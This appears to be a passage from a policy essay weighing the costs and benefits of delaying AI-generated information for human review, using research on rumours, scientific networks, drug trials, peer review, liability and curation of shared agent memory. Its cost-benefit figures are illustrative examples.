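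The limit applies when an agent compares its neighbour's old number with its own old number, which *The Most Exigent Eigenvalue* (2015) calls "self delay". But an agency whose report is on hold still knows its own current prediction. If each flood agency compared its current prediction with the other's delayed one, the two would eventually agree however long the messages took. The limit matters more for automated systems that work only from published figures, such as programs that adjust prices or power output in response to a shared feed.

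### Truth and rumour at different speeds

*Debunking Rumors in Networks* (Merlino, Pin and Tabasso, 2020) presents a model in which slower communication hurts true messages as much as rumours. A supporter of delays might hope that it would hurt rumours more.

Half of the people in the model lean towards the truth and half towards a rumour. Each starts out unaware of the subject, hears a message from a contact and decides how much effort to spend checking it. Someone whose check succeeds learns the truth. Otherwise, they believe whatever they already leaned towards. Either way, they then tell others and never change their minds. Informed people leave the population at a steady rate, and unaware newcomers take their place.

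In the long run, the ratio of people who believe the truth to people who believe the rumour is

truth / rumour = (1 + h − 2β(h − l)) / (1 − h)

The chance of a successful check is h for messages that go against a person's leaning and l for messages that fit it. The share of a person's contacts who lean the same way is β. Neither the number of contacts nor the speed of communication appears in the formula. They affect how many people hear about the subject, but not which side those people end up on. People also choose the same amount of checking at every speed.

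With invented values of h = 0.5, l = 0.2 and β = 0.6, the ratio is 2.28. If each informed person passes on enough messages to reach ten others before leaving, 63% of the population ends up believing the truth and 27% the rumour. If slower communication reduces that reach to two, the figures fall to 35% and 15%. In every hundred people, about 12 fewer believe the rumour, but 28 fewer believe the truth. Slowing communication is therefore worthwhile only if a false belief does more than 2.28 times as much harm as a true belief does good.

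Speed does matter if it takes time away from checking. Merlino and colleagues consider people who divide a limited amount of time between communication, checking and leisure. More messages leave less time for checking, so the rumour spreads more relative to the truth. Slower communication could reduce the rumour's share by giving people some of that time back. This is a better argument for a rate limit than for a latency floor. If a site holds each of its forty daily summaries for 24 hours, readers still receive forty a day and have no more time to check them.

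The model also suggests that a one-off burst of true messages won't change the long-run ratio, which is discouraging if the purpose of a hold is to give fact-checkers time to prepare a single correction. But this result follows partly from the assumption that nobody changes their mind, and the long run may not matter for a rumour about next week's election. Merlino and colleagues recommend making checking easier, for example by putting links to evidence next to a disputed claim.

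### When less contact helps

Slower sharing can help a group if it stops everyone from settling on the same wrong answer too soon. In *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (2007), the philosopher of science Kevin Zollman simulated communities of scientists. He reports that a community can be more reliable when its members know less about one another's results, but it also takes longer to reach a conclusion.

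For example, doctors might have to choose between an old drug that they know works for 50% of patients and a new one that, unknown to them, works for 55%. If a doctor tries the new drug on ten patients, there is about a 26% chance that it will work for fewer than five of them and look worse than the old one. If all the doctors see unlucky early results like these, they may all abandon the new drug, and then nobody collects the data that would show it is better. If the results reach only a few colleagues, doctors elsewhere can keep trying the new drug for longer. Weisberg, a philosopher who has reproduced some of these simulations, gives the same explanation.

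The benefit seems to be limited to difficult problems. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2015) varied the model's settings and found that the benefits of less connection were not robust. The drug example shows one reason. If each doctor treated 1,000 patients, the chance of the new drug working for fewer than half of them would be under 0.1%. With so few misleading results, limiting contact would mainly slow the spread of accurate ones. The effect requires small studies, few researchers or options nearly equal in quality. Some areas of medicine look like that, but it would be rash to base a general policy of delay on this result.

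*How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence* (Bernstein, Shore and Lazer, 2018) reports an experiment with real people, in which groups of three tried to find the shortest route through 25 cities on a map. Each person had 17 attempts. Members of some groups could see one another's routes in every round, some only in every third round, and some never.

| Contact within the group | Trials in which the group found the shortest route | Different routes tried per group |
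|---|---|---|
| Every round | 33.3% | 21.4 |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 |
| Never | 44.1% | 30.5 |

Members of groups with constant contact copied one another and explored less. Groups with no contact explored the most, but their average route was worse because weaker members had nobody to learn from. Groups with intermittent contact found the shortest route about as often as groups with no contact (the difference could be chance), and their average route was as good as that of groups with constant contact. Even the person with the best route in a group improved most when they saw the others' routes after a break, apparently by borrowing parts of worse ones.

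The advantage disappeared when participants could save their best route and reload it, because they stayed close to their saved routes and explored less. The three success rates were then 39.1%, 39.3% and 38.1%. Since most people who work on a computer can save their work, the benefit may be smaller in an office than in the experiment.

A minimum delay wouldn't recreate these breaks. If a journal holds every paper for two days, readers still see new papers every day, each two days late. Releasing each week's papers together on Friday would come closer, because researchers would have several days to work without seeing anyone else's latest results.

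Neither Zollman's model nor the experiment involved anyone approving content. Less contact helped because people kept trying different things, and it restricted good and bad ideas alike. Requiring approval may reduce that variety if a single reviewer rejects unusual ideas. The evidence therefore gives some support to pauses in sharing among people working on a hard problem, but none to the idea that the public benefits from receiving finished information later.

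### A month's wait for a drug

The harm from late information is easiest to measure when a treatment has a known effect. On 16 June 2020, researchers at the University of Oxford announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among people in hospital with severe COVID-19. The British government authorised its use the same day. The journal article, *Dexamethasone in Hospitalized Patients with Covid-19*, appeared 31 days later, on 17 July.

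The article reports deaths within 28 days in a randomised trial of more than 6,000 patients:

| Patients' condition at the start | Died with dexamethasone | Died with usual care |
|---|---|---|
| On a ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| On oxygen but not a ventilator | 23.3% | 26.2% |
| No help with breathing | 17.8% | 14.0% (difference could be chance) |

If the researchers had kept the result secret until the journal published it, about 120 more patients would have died for every 1,000 on ventilators who missed the drug because of the delay, and about 29 more for every 1,000 on oxygen alone. The total would have depended on how many doctors were already using steroids and how quickly the rest changed their practice. Even if only a few thousand patients had missed the drug, the delay would have caused many deaths.

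The table also shows why somebody should check a summary of the result. A headline saying that a steroid prevents COVID-19 deaths would leave out that patients who needed no help breathing did no better on the drug and may have done worse. A pharmacist with the trial's results could catch that omission in half an hour.

If patients arrive at a steady rate, the harm from waiting grows in proportion to the wait. A one-hour hold would have done about one seven-hundredth as much harm as the 31-day wait. For an urgent result like this one, it makes sense to find a reviewer immediately and release the summary as soon as the check is done, because a fixed wait after that would lead to more deaths without catching any errors.

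### Going around the gate

When information is delayed, authors can publish elsewhere and readers can look elsewhere, although the discussion so far has assumed that they wait. A patient who can't find the hospital's summary may ask a chatbot about the trial and receive an unchecked answer in seconds.

Zeve Sanderson and colleagues found signs that restricting messages on Twitter shifted them to other platforms in *Twitter flagged Donald Trump's tweets with election misinformation* (2021). After the 2020 election, Twitter put warning labels on some of Trump's tweets and blocked people from sharing others. The blocked messages appeared more often and got more attention on Facebook, Instagram and Reddit than those Twitter had only labelled or left alone. The blocking may not have caused this difference, because Twitter may have blocked the messages that people most wanted to share. But the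 finding shows that a restriction on one platform may not keep a message from the public.

The people who leave may be the ones whose claims most need checking. Suppose a site receives 100 posts a day, ten of them false, and its reviewers stop eight of the ten, so two get through. Now suppose the people behind five of the false posts expect rejection and publish on an unmoderated site instead, and the reviewers stop four of the remaining five. The original site's record improves because it releases only one false post a day, but six reach the public across the two sites. If the other site has a tenth of the audience, review still reduces the number of people who see a false post. If its audience is just as large, review prevents only half as much exposure as it would if nobody had left.

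A rumour is even harder to deal with once it moves from a public page to an encrypted group chat, where fact-checkers and critics cannot see it. Public corrections on X can take hours to gain approval, but anyone who reads the post can then see them. A hold that drives people into closed groups may therefore reduce the checking that open publication allows.

Competitors who don't wait gain an advantage as well. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein measured this among scientists who work out the structures of proteins. *Scooped!* compares teams that were racing to publish the same structure. The losing teams usually still published, but they received about 20% fewer citations. *Race to the Bottom* finds that scientists finished the most promising structures faster and did lower-quality work on them. The prospect of losing a race seems to make people cut corners on the results that others are most likely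 to use.

The same pressure would affect two health websites that summarise the blood-pressure trial. If both take a day to check their summaries, neither gains an advantage over the other. If only one does, the other gets the first day's readers and perhaps the links that put it at the top of search results. Each site may prefer that both check, yet publish at once because it can't trust the other to wait. A common rule could remove the advantage of publishing first, but it would have to cover every source that patients might use, including chatbots and publishers in other countries.

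A careful site can partly make up for being late if readers learn that it is more reliable. This works better for a newspaper that people read every day than for a health page they find once through a search. Once a rival has published the false claim about strokes, the hospital's delay also does more harm. Its accurate summary would now correct that claim, and patients have only the false version until the hospital releases it.

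## When a hold is worth its cost, and what else can be done

Whether stopping errors is worth the delay to true claims, as premise 4 requires, varies from claim to claim. A simple rule, offered only as an illustration, shows what the answer depends on. Hold a claim if

p × q × H > (1 − p) × c × d + r

On the left, p is the chance that the claim is false, q is the chance that review catches a false claim, and H is the harm avoided by catching one. On the right, c is the loss from delaying a true claim by one day, d is the number of days it waits, and r is the cost of the review. H, c and r must be in the same units, such as money or days of illness. Nobody has measured them for AI-generated information, so the numbers below are invented.

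Suppose 5% of the hospital's summaries are false and the pharmacist catches 70% of those. A false summary does 1,000 units of harm, each day's delay to a true one does 10, and the pharmacist's half-hour counts as 5. The expected benefit of holding a summary is 0.05 × 0.7 × 1,000 = 35 units of harm prevented. A two-day hold adds 0.95 × 10 × 2 + 5 = 24 units, so it is worthwhile. A seven-day hold adds 71.5, about twice the benefit. A hold breaks even at about 3.2 days.

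If the summary is an urgent warning and each day's delay costs 100, a two-day hold costs 195 and is clearly not worthwhile. The hospital should still have the warning checked if someone can finish the check within about seven and a half hours.

The benefit depends on someone checking the summary before release. Under a latency floor, the pharmacist might reach only one summary in ten in time. The chance of catching an error then drops from 70% to 7%, and the benefit drops from 35 to 3.5. If she reaches none, q is zero and no floor is worth having.

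The rule also applies to only one claim at a time. If all forty of a day's summaries had the figures in the example, a two-day hold would seem worthwhile for every one, but it would be worthwhile only for the four the pharmacist could check.

### When reviewers reject true claims

So far, the only harm to a true claim is delay. But reviewers sometimes reject true claims, and then readers may never see them. If f is the chance that a reviewer rejects a true claim and B is the value lost when that happens, the right side of the rule becomes

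(1 − p) × (c × d + f × B) + r

Suppose B is 500. The two-day hold then looks much less attractive:

| True summaries wrongly rejected | Cost of a two-day hold (benefit: 35) | Longest worthwhile hold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 3.2 days |
| 2% | 33.5 | 2.2 days |
| 5% | 47.75 | 16 hours |
| 6.3% | 54 | None |

At 6.3%, or about one true summary in sixteen, even an instant review does as much harm as good.

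A stricter reviewer may therefore make the overall result worse. If the pharmacist became more suspicious and caught 90% of errors, the benefit would rise to 45. But if she also rejected 5% of true summaries, up from 2%, a two-day hold would do 47.75 in harm and would no longer be worthwhile. Letting the writer answer her objection and resubmit would help a lot, because a wrong rejection would then delay the summary by a few more days instead of blocking it for good.

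### Publishing first and checking afterwards

The rule compares a hold with publishing and never checking. Many publishers can do better by publishing now and doing the same check over the next two days. The review is the same either way, so r drops out. The hold's only advantage is then that it prevents harm a later correction can't.

In the example, the loss from delaying true summaries with a two-day hold is 19. The hold is better than publishing first and checking later only if more than 54% of the harm (19 out of 35) would happen before the correction or survive it. That is likely for advice that patients act on the same day, but unlikely for a page that hardly anyone reads in its first week. The comparison assumes that the later check happens, although it is easier to skip once the summary is public.

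The fullest case for publishing first concerns academic journals. In *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?*, Heesen and Bright (2021) argue that journals should stop reviewing papers before publication. Scientists would instead post their work on an open archive when they thought it was ready. Journals would then review the posted papers and publish collections of the ones they chose. Heesen and Bright compare this system with the current one by how efficiently each produces knowledge.

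Heesen and Bright argue that reviewing papers before publication has serious drawbacks. While a paper waits, other scientists can't build on it and may waste time repeating the work, and reviewers spend time they could use for their own research. Heesen and Bright also doubt that reviewers catch much. They cite a study of a leading medical journal whose reviewers agreed about what to do with manuscripts barely more often than they would have by chance. On fraud, they quote a criminologist's remark that "reading a paper is neither a replication nor a lie-detecting device".

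Heesen and Bright admit two difficulties. First, journalists and policymakers use peer review as a sign that a claim is respectable, and might have nothing to replace it. Heesen and Bright reply that the sign is less reliable than people think and that journals could still provide one later. Second, famous scientists might get even more attention if unknown ones couldn't win readers by getting into a good journal. Heesen and Bright say that nobody knows which system is worse on this point.

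Darrell Rowbottom (2022) replies in *Peer Review May Not Be Such a Bad Idea* that they ignore the cost of changing systems, the biases that review before publication may avoid, and the harm from the extra papers scientists would publish. Other defenders accept some of the criticism. In *A Defense of Peer Review*, Elton concedes that plenty of junk gets into top journals but wants to strengthen the system. In Briscoe Lab's *In Praise of Peer Review* (2024), an editor of the journal *Development* supports posting papers early but still considers peer review invaluable.

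Heesen and Bright's argument applies only partly to AI output. It relies on scientists wanting to be recognised for good work, which gives them a reason not to post rubbish. A model that writes forty summaries a day has no career to protect, though its operator may care about its own reputation. Rowbottom's worry about the number of papers is also more serious when an extra paper costs almost nothing to produce.

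The evidence on reviewers' disagreement has little bearing on the hospital. Two reviewers who disagree about whether a paper is important can still both spot a wrong number in it, and the pharmacist's job is closer to spotting the wrong number. Publishing first makes most sense for something like an AI-written proof, whose readers are mathematicians who can judge it for themselves, and much less sense for medical advice to patients.

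### Labels, and one check for many readers

A publisher can also release a claim at once and mark it "unvalidated", which lets each reader decide whether to wait for validation instead of making everyone wait. A cardiologist who can look up the trial risks little by reading an unchecked summary, while a patient deciding whether to stop a medicine has good reason to wait.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge*, describe a detailed version of such a label. Their "Knowledge Object" is a record of a claim, its evidence, the conditions under which it applies, and who has checked it. In their example, an AI coding assistant warns that a common way of sharing a database connection causes faults in busy web services. The record cites 12 incident reports, and Alice, a senior engineer, has confirmed the warning for web services. Six weeks later, her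 colleague Bob finds a case where the warning doesn't apply and adds the exception, so later users see Alice's approval along with its limits.

Experts would check only the high-stakes records, and each check could serve many users. This argument is sound but limited. The harm from an error and the harm from delay both grow with the number of readers, but the time a review takes doesn't. Suppose the hospital's figures are for a summary with 100 readers. With 14 readers or fewer, the expected benefit is below 5, so the check isn't worth the pharmacist's time even if nobody has to wait for it. With 10,000 readers, the pharmacist's time is trivial by comparison, but the longest worthwhile hold is only 3.7 days, compared with 3.2 for 100 readers. A large audience is therefore a much stronger reason to check a claim than to delay it for longer.

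One mistaken check can also mislead many users. If the pharmacist misses 30% of errors, about 1.6% of the summaries she approves are still false. That is much better than 5%, but readers see that an expert has approved the summaries and may stop looking for mistakes. Alice's approval has a similar problem if people apply it outside web services. Liu and colleagues offer no data on how often this would happen, but they suggest small trials over the next year or two to see whether validated records reduce later errors.

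### Results that nobody understands

A label can also show whether anyone understands a claim, which is separate from whether it is true. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, assume for the sake of argument that AI outperforms human researchers, and ask what people should still do. They propose distinguishing "verified" findings from "understood" ones. A finding is verified once an accepted method has confirmed it, such as repeating the experiment or checking a proof by machine. It is understood if people can also explain, defend and challenge it.

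Researchers reporting an AI-found result would have to state whether any human can explain why it holds. Anyone who later relied on an unexplained result in an argument would have to disclose that. Heidari and Mohseni want funders to pay for explaining such results, starting with those that would be harmful if wrong and those that many other findings depend on.

None of this requires waiting. A treatment that works in clinical trials could go to patients while researchers try to find out why it works. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a full explanation of how it works. In exceptional emergencies, Heidari and Mohseni would let AI do the research without human understanding, if the people affected or their representatives agreed democratically and the researchers disclosed it. They are more concerned about companies that release results faster than researchers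 can examine them, because this makes understanding harder.

The scheme depends on honest labels. Heidari and Mohseni think false labels can be detected because colleagues can question an author who claims to understand a result, whereas nobody can see whether the author used AI in private. This seems right for a few important papers, but checking labels this way would be much harder for the 372 families of results that OpenAI released in one day.

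People who understand a result can often tell where it stops applying. An engineer who relies on a formula that nobody can explain doesn't have that warning, so a label reading "verified but not understood" is useful even though a result with that label is no more likely to be false.

### Making publishers pay for harm

Publishers may do too little checking because other people suffer the consequences. Suppose a false summary does 1,000 units of harm to patients but the hospital loses only 50 in reputation. A check saves the hospital 0.05 × 0.7 × 50 = 1.75 units and costs it 5, so it has no reason to check. If it had to compensate patients in full, it would have a reason. Supporters of liability like that it lets the publisher choose the cheapest way to avoid harm and doesn't require an official to read anything before release.

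Courts already hold some companies responsible for what their AI systems tell customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered an airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. Cases about general information are usually harder to win. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after they used a mushroom encyclopedia to decide which mushrooms to eat. An American appeals court ruled that the publisher had no duty to investigate the book's accuracy. A hospital that publishes medical advice in its own name might have a greater duty, but a patient would still have to prove that the summary caused the injury.

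Liability can also make publishers too cautious. The hospital would pay for harm from false summaries, but nobody would sue it for publishing a true one late. If each day's delay lost the hospital only 1 unit and patients another 9, the longest hold worthwhile for the hospital would rise from 3.2 days to about 32.

### Memory that AI agents share

AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with many steps. Some store what they learn so that they or other agents can use it later. For example, an agent that shops online might record that when a payment page times out, it is best to check for an existing order before trying again, so that the next agent doesn't pay twice.

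Unchecked entries are a particular problem here because agents combine them. If a conclusion depends on ten entries, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60%. An agent may then store the conclusion as a new entry that looks as reliable as the rest. Liu and colleagues point out that current memory systems don't separate confirmed claims from speculation, and that errors persist and spread once an agent has stored them.

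Some entries are doubtful from the start. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* notes that if an agent tries many ideas, a few will seem to work by chance. Others may have worked only because of quirks in the agent's model or tool. The paper's proposed record would therefore show whether a claim was observed, inferred or hypothesised, and a newer agent would retest the claims it inherited.

Labels may work better for agents than for people, because a program can enforce them. For example, an operator could let agents read unvalidated entries but block any payment or deletion that relies on one. Nothing similar stops a patient from acting on an unvalidated summary after reading it.

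Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, designed a procedure for agents to vote on what enters a shared store. Votes stay hidden until voting closes, and agents with better records have more influence. Johnson tested it in a simulation with 100 agents, of which 40% were honest in a moderate scenario and 25% in a harder one. The rest were lazy, malicious, faulty or otherwise unreliable. Five agents reviewed each entry.

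| | Accepted entries that were good: moderate | Good entries accepted: moderate | Accepted entries that were good: hard | Good entries accepted: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 50.9% | 100% | 43.0% | 100% |
| One agent decides | 69.0% | 84.4% | 62.1% | 77.1% |
| Majority vote | 79.1% | 97.1% | 74.0% | 90.3% |
| Johnson's procedure | 82.6% | 99.4% | 80.7% | 97.3% |

Hiding the votes helped most. When votes were visible, the share of accepted entries that were good fell to 74.4% in the moderate scenario and 72.1% in the hard one, lower than under a plain majority vote. This benefit was partly built into the simulation, since Johnson programmed a tenth of the agents to copy the voter with the highest reputation. Giving more weight to agents with good records added 3.2 points in the moderate scenario and 6.9 in the hard one. Discussion before the vote made no significant difference,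 but the simulated agents didn't exchange arguments. Those who took part in discussion were only made a little more accurate.

Nearly one in five accepted entries still fell below Johnson's quality threshold. Johnson acknowledges that this may be too many for a reliable store, although some of those entries were partly right. The simulation also used no real language models. If all five reviewers ran on the same model, they might miss the same errors, and a unanimous vote would be little evidence of an entry's quality.

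Johnson also replayed 1,670 of X's Community Notes through the procedure. It matched X's verdict on 98.9% of them, compared with 99.1% for a simple majority. On the 198 notes with 15 ratings or fewer, it did better than the majority, but only by three notes (1.5 percentage points).

Most entries would never go to a vote. By default, Johnson's design accepts an entry if no agent objects within a few hours, for example three for a low-risk topic and six for a sensitive one. This is a latency floor, a minimum delay, during which agents can object. Johnson's reason is that agents who approve everything do no damage if approvals don't count. But silence may also mean that no agent read the entry. The simulation left this route out, so the part of the design that would handle most entries is untested.

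### Four cases

The same rule gives very different answers for different kinds of claim. Here are invented but plausible figures for four of them:

| | p | q | H | c | r | Longest worthwhile hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine summary | 0.05 | 0.7 | 100 | 1 a day | 5 | None |
| Drug-safety warning | 0.2 | 0.8 | 5,000 | 500 a day | 50 | 1.9 days |
| Earthquake alert | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10,000 | 50,000 a second | 0 | 0.02 seconds |
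| Machine-checked proof | 0.02 | 0.7 | 1,000 | 1 a day | 5 | 9 days |

The routine summary might cover a small trial of two breakfast cereals. An error would do little harm, so the expected benefit of a check is too small to justify it. The hospital should publish the summary with an "unvalidated" label and have the pharmacist check a random sample. If the sample showed that a third of such summaries were false, the expected benefit of a check would rise from 3.5 to about 23, and checking each one would be worthwhile. At that error rate, the hospital should probably stop using the model.

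The drug-safety warning might be about a blood-pressure drug and an antibiotic. A false warning could make patients stop taking a medicine they need, so it is worth having an expert check the warning the same day.

The expert should check both whether the warning is true and what it leaves out. In 1995, British regulators warned that newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of blood clots compared with older ones. This was correct, but it left out the absolute risk, which had risen only from about one in 7,000 women to two in 7,000. *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* (Gigerenzer et al., 2007) reports that many women stopped taking the pill, and that there were an estimated 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the next year.

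A claim that a drug has a modest extra benefit can wait much longer. With the same chance of error and the same harm, but a loss of 10 for each day of delay, a hold would be worthwhile for up to about three months.

Any human review of an earthquake alert would take too long. Automatic systems detect the first waves and may give people twenty seconds to take cover, so spending that time on a check would make the alert useless. Developers have to do the checking in advance, by testing the software and setting rules, such as requiring several sensors to detect the waves. Some false alarms will still get through, which is acceptable if most alerts are real. In January 2018, for example, Japan's system mistook two small earthquakes for one large one and sent an alert to the Tokyo area.

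By contrast, holding an AI-written post that predicts an earthquake next Tuesday does almost no harm. Nobody can reliably predict earthquakes to the day, so p is close to 1.

For a machine-checked proof, the remaining risk is mainly a mismatch between the formal version and the paper, like the one in the Navier–Stokes proof. In the table, the 2% is the chance of such a mismatch, and r is the cost of having one expert compare the formal statement with the paper's theorem. This comparison is worth doing before release because r is small and few theorems are urgent. A full study of the proof might cost 500 units, far more than the 14 it would be expected to save. OpenAI or anyone else with such a proof could publish it after the comparison, marked as verified but not understood, and let mathematicians work out afterwards why the theorem is true.
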